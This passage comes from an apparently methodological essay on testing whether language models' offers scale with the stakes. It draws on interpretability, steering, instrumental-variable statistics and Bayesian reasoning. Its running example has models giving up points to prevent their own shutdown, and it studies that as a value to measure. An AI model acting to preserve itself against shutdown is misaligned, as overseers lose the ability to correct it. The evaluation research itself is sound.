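Swaps of this kind can work for arithmetic. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, gave Google's Gemma4-12B-it sums with answers up to 99. In one late layer, which has 3,840 dimensions, they found 22 directions that carried the result. Replacing the values along those directions with values from another sum produced the other sum's answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases. Some of the directions affected only the answer's second digit, so a tester should score the whole offer, not just its first token.

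The directions do not transfer perfectly. When Juan and colleagues reused directions between typed sums and images of the same kind of sum, they recovered only 53 per cent of the effect. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) learned its edits from one wording of an addition problem, and they transferred well to two other wordings but much less well to a third. A tester should therefore learn the directions from a prompt as close as possible to the scope prompt, such as the version about human lives, which differs by only a few words. A method that looks for changes in the answer cannot learn them from the scope prompt itself, because its answers never change.

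#### When an edit does nothing, or too much

If an edit has no effect, the edit itself may be at fault. When Levy and Geva shifted a model's internal representation of a number in a straight line, they got exactly the intended number in less than 1 per cent of cases, far less often than when they rotated the representation of one digit. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), a model kept giving the original number after the researchers shifted its internal representation. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the researchers could read from a model's states whether an addition involved a carry, but replacing those states never produced the expected answer in 64 pairs of problems. They acknowledge that they may have edited the wrong places.

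A large effect can also be misleading. Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its states to push its behaviour in some direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that its steering vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally, and that vectors of natural size had almost no effect. An offer that rises only after such a large push is weak evidence of how the model normally handles a million jobs.

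Several precautions reduce both risks. Wu and colleagues scale each push to the size of the model's internal state, choose the layer and strength on one set of examples and score the result on another, and require that random directions not produce the same effect. They developed these rules for concepts such as Paris, but the same rules apply to numbers. Laubrock compares each direction with 100 control directions and adds a positive control, the direction along which the model's own answers vary, because the method is not working if pushing along that direction does not change the answers.

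#### Reading a reaction instead of a number

Researchers can also check whether changing a number changes the model's internal reaction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. They then gave the model a message from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol, and varied only the number of milligrams. Anthropic reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active, before the model had written any of its reply.

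One proposal is to record the same directions during a scope test, though for closed models only their developers could do this. This would help because internal readings aren't capped at 100. However, activity in the "afraid" direction shows only that the model represents the situation as frightening, perhaps for the user, not that the model has a stake in it.

The link between these directions and preferences also differs between models. In Claude, steering along the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity strengthened its preference for that activity. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. The emotion directions responded to numbers as expected in 19 of 24 combinations of prompt and emotion, but steering along the positive directions made the model like the activities slightly less on average.

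### Refusals and full answer scales

Most of these controls don't rule out two rival explanations. A model may refuse to trade at any stake, either by avoiding the harm no matter what it must give up or by offering nothing no matter how large the harm is. Or its answer for the smaller stake may already be close to the top of the scale.

| Control | Could the model be refusing at any stake? | Could the answer scale be full? |
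|---|---|---|
| Numeracy check | Yes | Yes |
| Factual task | Yes | Yes |
| Four notations | Yes | Yes |
| Small numbers or familiar units | Yes | Yes |
| References or joint presentation | Yes | Less likely, if the model can spread out its answers |
| Reasoning or a calculator | Yes, though the reasoning may reveal it | Yes |
| Reference good | Yes, if it refuses only for the good under test | No, if both goods start at the same level |
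| Probe and intervention | Yes | Yes, unless the tester reads a reaction internally |

Refusals are harder to rule out than misread numbers, because a model can understand a number perfectly and still have a fixed policy about the subject. *Beyond Mimicry* suggests that safety training may explain why Claude models so rarely gave up points. A model with such a policy about its own shutdown would still scale its answers with the number of human lives at stake, so even a comparison with human lives as the reference good cannot distinguish the policy from indifference to shutdown.

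The direct way to test for a refusal in the points game is to vary how many points the model must give up to avoid the harm, such as 1, then 10, then 1,000. If the model switches its choice at some number of points, the tester can find that number for each stake and calculate a slope from the numbers and the stakes. The tester can't calculate a slope if the model never switches, or if it always offers zero points, since zero has no logarithm. In both cases, the tester should report a refusal rather than a slope of 0.

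An apparent refusal may also be a habit of picking one answer. Reversing the order of the options could reveal this, and Alexander and Kling, who listed "No" before "Yes" in every question, plan to try it. If ratings are already at the top of the scale, the test can use a question without an upper limit, or make the smaller stake mild enough to leave room for a higher rating.

A model that doubts the million jobs exist is harder to detect. The tester could ask it in a separate conversation how many jobs the arrangement would really spare. This check is also a proposal, and it has the same weakness as every numeracy check, which is that the belief the model reports may not be the one behind its offer.

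Finally, a model may not have a single value to find. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked models several types of question about flights, rental flats and hotel rooms, and found that no one set of dollar values could account for all the answers. If a model's values for its own shutdown depend as much on the type of question, offering it points and asking it to choose between two outcomes could produce different slopes even when it reads every numeral correctly.

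## Calculating what a failed scope test shows

A failed scope test is easier to interpret when the tester has a second slope to compare it with. In an invented example, a tester asks two models how many points they would give up to spare copies of themselves 100 alphabetising jobs, and then 1,000,000. Both offer 20 points for the hundred and 80 for the million. The offer rises fourfold while the number of jobs rises 10,000-fold, so the scope slope is log 4 ÷ log 10,000, or about 0.15. The tester decided beforehand that any slope below 0.5 fails, a stricter threshold than the earlier 0.1, so both models fail.

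In separate conversations, the tester asks how many hours the jobs would take in total at three minutes each. The right answers are 5 hours and 50,000 hours.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Points offered to spare 100 jobs | 20 | 20 |
| Points offered to spare 1,000,000 jobs | 80 | 80 |
| Hours estimated for 100 jobs | 5 | 5 |
| Hours estimated for 1,000,000 jobs | about 41,600 | about 32 |
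| Scope slope | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Slope of the estimates | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Corrected scope slope | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The corrected scope slope is the scope slope divided by the slope of the estimates, as in the storage example. It measures how fast the offer grows with the size as the model represented it. Model C represented nearly the whole difference in size, so the correction changes almost nothing and it still fails the test. Model D's failure was a false negative, because it would have offered about 20,000 points if it had represented the million accurately.

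The estimates do not have to be correct for this to work, because a model that always doubles the hours has the same slope as one that gets them right. Errors are more serious when their proportion changes with the size of the number. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that when models state their confidence as a number, the answers cluster in a narrow range. If similar clustering flattened Model C's estimates to a slope of 0.25, its corrected slope would be 0.60, and a real failure would look like a false negative.

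The opposite error is also possible. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that a number in the prompt can shift a model's stated count of the errors it has found in a text. If Model D based its estimate on the digits in the prompt, the slope would be close to 1 and would hide the false negative.

### The stated number as an instrument

Economists use the same division to measure the effect of something they cannot set. They look for an instrument, a third factor that changes the supposed cause and has no other influence on the outcome. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, explains the method with data from the Fulton fish market in New York. The price and quantity of fish sold each day depend on both buyers and sellers, so comparing price with quantity does not show how buyers respond to price. Storms at sea make fish harder to catch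 but give buyers no obvious reason to want more or less of it. On stormy days the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher and the logarithm of the quantity was 0.36 lower. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives a slope of about −1.1, so buyers bought roughly 1 per cent less for each 1 per cent rise in price.

In a scope test, the stated number takes the place of the weather, the represented magnitude takes the place of the price, and the offer takes the place of the quantity sold. The tester can choose the numeral but cannot directly set the size the model takes it to stand for. For Model D, the calculation is

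corrected slope = log(80 ÷ 20) ÷ log(32 ÷ 5) = 0.75.

The stated numbers are missing from this formula because both slopes divide by the same log 10,000, which cancels.

The method requires the instrument to vary independently of everything else that affects the outcome, which a tester can arrange by choosing the number at random for each conversation. It also requires the numeral to affect the offer only through the represented magnitude. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and Imbens calls it the "most critical, and typically most controversial" assumption of the method. In one of his examples, researchers sent randomly chosen doctors a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. The letters raised vaccination by about 12 percentage points. Flu-related hospital admissions were 1.5 points lower, although that difference could be chance. Dividing the fall in admissions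 by the rise in vaccination attributes the whole fall to the vaccine, which would be wrong if some doctors also responded to the letter by taking other precautions.

As in the storage example, the model must also interpret the numeral as the same size when it makes the offer and when it gives the estimate.

A corrected slope can apply to only a minority of conversations. Suppose Model D reads the million correctly in one conversation out of five and takes it for 100 in the others. Its estimates would have an average slope of 0.20, and the corrected slope of 0.75 would apply only to that fifth of conversations. The flu result likewise applies only to patients whose vaccination depended on the letter. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who found it "hard to make any sense of" an average for such a group. His objection is weaker here, because the tester wants to know what the model offers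 when it reads the number correctly.

### When the numeral affects the offer in other ways

The exclusion restriction fails if a model offers more just because a numeral is longer. Cacioli found that the logarithm of the number accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances between models' internal states, and the number of digits for 8 to 15 per cent. Size and length rise together among powers of ten, but other pairs of numbers separate them. Going from 999 to 1,000 jobs adds a digit but only one job, while going from 1,000 to 9,999 adds nearly 9,000 jobs without adding a digit.

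Roundness can also affect a model's offers. A model might treat 1,000,000 as a loose guess and 1,038,417 as an exact count, and offer more for the second because it seems more credible. If a model only offers round amounts, such as 20, 50 or 100 points, its answers cannot show a small change. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists number frequency, rounding conventions and tokenization among the reasons for testing models on different numerical scales. It leaves open whether a model whose answers match the prompt's percentages less often is copying less, or whether other answers are just easier for it to produce.

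Even an irrelevant number can pull an answer towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied this in Qwen and Llama models with seven to eight billion parameters. They measured how far an irrelevant number shifted each model from the correct option in a multiple-choice question towards the option that matched the number. Within a model, low and high numbers had their effect through largely the same internal pathways. Anchoring could therefore make a model raise its offer when the prompt mentions a million of something, regardless of what the something is.

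Telling a model to treat the numeral as a number may not be enough to prevent such effects. When Marjieh and colleagues labelled the numbers in their similarity test as integers, the number of character edits needed to turn one numeral into the other still accounted by itself for 16 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings, compared with 21 per cent without the label.

These effects distort the corrected slope more when the model has taken in less of the number. Suppose one of them adds 0.05 to the scope slope. Removing it lowers Model C's corrected slope from 0.15 to 0.10, but it lowers Model D's from 0.75 to 0.50, because the correction divides Model D's scope slope, including the unwanted 0.05, by 0.20. Model D would then barely pass. A tester can repeat this calculation with several values and report how large a direct effect would have to be to change the verdict. Statisticians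 have formal methods that allow for direct effects of an instrument, such as the one in *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026).

### When the estimates are nearly flat too

If the model's estimates hardly change with the stated number, the corrected slope has a denominator close to zero and can take almost any value. Suppose every slope has a standard error of 0.02, which a tester would get from 50 conversations per quantity if individual answers typically varied by a factor of about 2.5.

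| Scope slope | Slope of the estimates | Corrected slope | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 1.03 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 5.0 | Above 2.0, or below −16 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.67 | Every possible slope |

These intervals use a method that Anderson and Rubin published in 1949. It takes a candidate value for the corrected slope, multiplies it by the slope of the estimates, and subtracts the product from the scope slope. If the difference could plausibly be zero, the candidate stays in the interval.

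With slopes of 0.02 and 0.03, the method rules out no candidates, so the test provides no evidence on whether the model is completely indifferent to the extra jobs or values each one equally. With slopes of 0.15 and 0.03, the method rules out everything between −16 and 2.0. A model is unlikely to value jobs that steeply, so the numeral probably affected the offer in some other way, or the estimates understate what the model took in.

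The more familiar interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, hides the problem. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) points out that such intervals always have finite limits, whereas Anderson and Rubin's may not. For slopes of 0.02 and 0.03, the familiar interval would run from about −0.9 to 2.2.

In a well-known case of false precision that Imbens recounts, two economists used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings. Other researchers replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones, which could not have affected anybody's schooling, and still got estimates that looked precise. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2020) argues that an infinite interval, though it may be disappointing, is informative because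 it shows that the data cannot support a conclusion.

A common rule of thumb is that the slope of the estimates, divided by its standard error and then squared, should be more than 10. With a standard error of 0.02, the slope would need to be above about 0.063. *Weak-instrument-robust subvector inference in instrumental variables regression* (2024) cites a proof that when this rule is met, in large samples, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true value at least 85 per cent of the time.

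### Four combinations of results

A tester who has only a pass or fail from a numeracy check cannot calculate a corrected slope, but can still combine that result with the result of the scope test.

| | Offers scale with the number | Offers stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the numeracy check** | The model can read the number and its offers follow it. It probably values the larger stake more, unless it copied the number or recognised the test. | Evidence that the model does not value the larger stake more, unless it did not use the number, refused to trade or had reached the top of the scale. |
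| **Fails the numeracy check** | The check may be faulty, or the numeral may have affected the offer without the model taking in its size. | No conclusion. The tester should make the number easier to read and repeat the test. |

If a model fails the numeracy check but its offers still scale with the quantity, it may be acting on information that it cannot report. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes training a model to avoid certain ingredients. The model's compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, while its score for listing the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A numeracy check can also be harder than the scope test. Yuchi and colleagues found that models generally answered mixed-notation questions less accurately as the numbers got larger or longer, but that probes of the models' internal states did not become less accurate.

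Passing the numeracy check is weak evidence that a model understood the numbers in the scope test if the two tests present them in different formats. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models that accept text and images dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini responded to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost when they read it in text, but their slopes often fell almost to zero when the dilemma was in an image. A tester who ran the numeracy check in text and the scope test in images would wrongly blame the models' values for the flat slopes.

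### How much a control adds

Bayes' rule shows how far a failed test should change someone's mind. The odds that a model does not value the larger stake more, after a failure, are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = failure rate among non-valuing models ÷ failure rate among valuing models.

A valuing model here is one that values the larger stake more. Suppose 90 per cent of non-valuing models fail the test, and 40 per cent of valuing models also fail because of misread numbers and other problems. A non-valuing model is then 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25 times as likely to fail as a valuing one. If a control cuts the 40 per cent to 10 per cent, this ratio rises to 9.

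| Probability before the test that the model is non-valuing | After a failure without the control | After a failure with the control |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 69% |
| 50% | 69% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

Someone who began undecided would still have nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong about a model that failed without the control.

A control can lower the failure rate by making the number easier to understand or by excluding models that did not understand it. Suppose that 100 models value the larger stake more, but 40 of them fail the test, 33 because they did not use the right size. If the control identifies all 33, the tester can exclude them, leaving 7 failures among 67 models, or about 10 per cent. The 33 excluded models do value the larger stake more, so a flat result from a model like them is not evidence of indifference.

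Some controls also help non-valuing models to pass. Showing a model all the quantities at once might cut failures among valuing models from 40 to 10 per cent, but also cut failures among non-valuing models from 90 to 50 per cent, because some would match their answers to the list. A failure would then be stronger evidence that a model is non-valuing, because the likelihood ratio would rise from 2.25 to 5. But a pass would be much weaker evidence that a model is valuing, because valuing models would pass only 1.8 times as often as non-valuing ones (90 per cent against 50), compared with six times as often without the control (60 per cent against 10).

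Repeating the same test provides less evidence than running independent tests. Ten independent failures at 2.25 each would give a combined ratio of more than 3,000. But a model that misreads a numeral once will probably misread it again, so ten failures on one prompt may provide little more evidence than one.

Nobody seems to have measured these failure rates for any scope test of AI values. A tester could estimate the rate for models that value the good by running the test on reference goods such as human lives. The rate for models that don't value the good is harder to estimate, because the tester needs a good that the model is known not to care about.

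### Numbers that a model can report but does not use

People can reasonably disagree about how to interpret a model that states the number correctly when asked but doesn't use it when making its offer. Similar gaps between what a model works out and what it does appear in tasks unrelated to welfare. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 27B play a game in which each button gives an uncertain reward. The model had to score the buttons with a standard formula and then act on the scores. Its scores identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time and chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time.

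In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved around a small grid with walls and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The study separates three causes of a bad move: a wrong belief, a wrong preference, and correct information that the model fails to act on. Its measurements cannot show which of these caused any particular mistake.

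The gap can also arise earlier, between what a model encodes and what it writes. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe of Qwen 2.5 7B's internal states distinguished hazardous from harmless medical cases almost perfectly, but the model's written answers identified 45 per cent of the hazards.

One argument for calling unused numbers a failure of value is that valuing a million jobs more than a hundred means letting the difference affect what one will give up. On this view, a model that knows the difference and ignores it does not value the larger stake more. Nobody would call the students who knowingly favoured the smaller refugee camp innumerate. A more practical argument is that an indifferent model has no reason to use the number. If we always excused a flat result because the model hadn't used the number, no result could count as evidence of indifference.

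The case for calling this a failure of numeracy is that understanding a number includes being able to apply it. If the size never reached the step that assigns a value, the offer isn't evidence of how the model would value that size. Similarly, the model on the grid had a clear goal, and its mistakes aren't evidence that it likes walking into walls. The buyers of music dictionaries also read the number of entries correctly but needed a comparison before they could use it.

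Both sides could accept the earlier control, in which the tester supplies the arithmetic and asks for an immediate offer. A flat offer would support the failure-of-value reading, and a steep one would support the numeracy reading unless the sentence supplying the arithmetic had worked as a hint. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that its second-choice move was correct. Even among cases where the model's confidence in another move had been at least 95 per cent, this changed its choice 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in under 10 per cent of cases overall. A tester should therefore include a neutral sentence as a comparison.

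The model may also have no settled value for the jobs. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models construct their valuations in response to the question. If so, the tester should report a slope for each way of asking.

The flat offer, whatever its cause, is enough to predict what the model will do in the same situation. But if the model did not use the number, the tester cannot tell whether it minds the larger stake until they have tried supplying the size.

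The choice also affects how much a numeracy check helps. Suppose that, of the 33 models that failed because they did not use the right size, 13 misread the numeral and 20 could report it but did not use it. A numeracy check catches only the 13. If the other 20 still count as valuing models, 27 of the remaining 87 valuing models fail, and the likelihood ratio is 2.9. If they count as non-valuing, 7 of the remaining 67 fail, and the ratio is almost 9.
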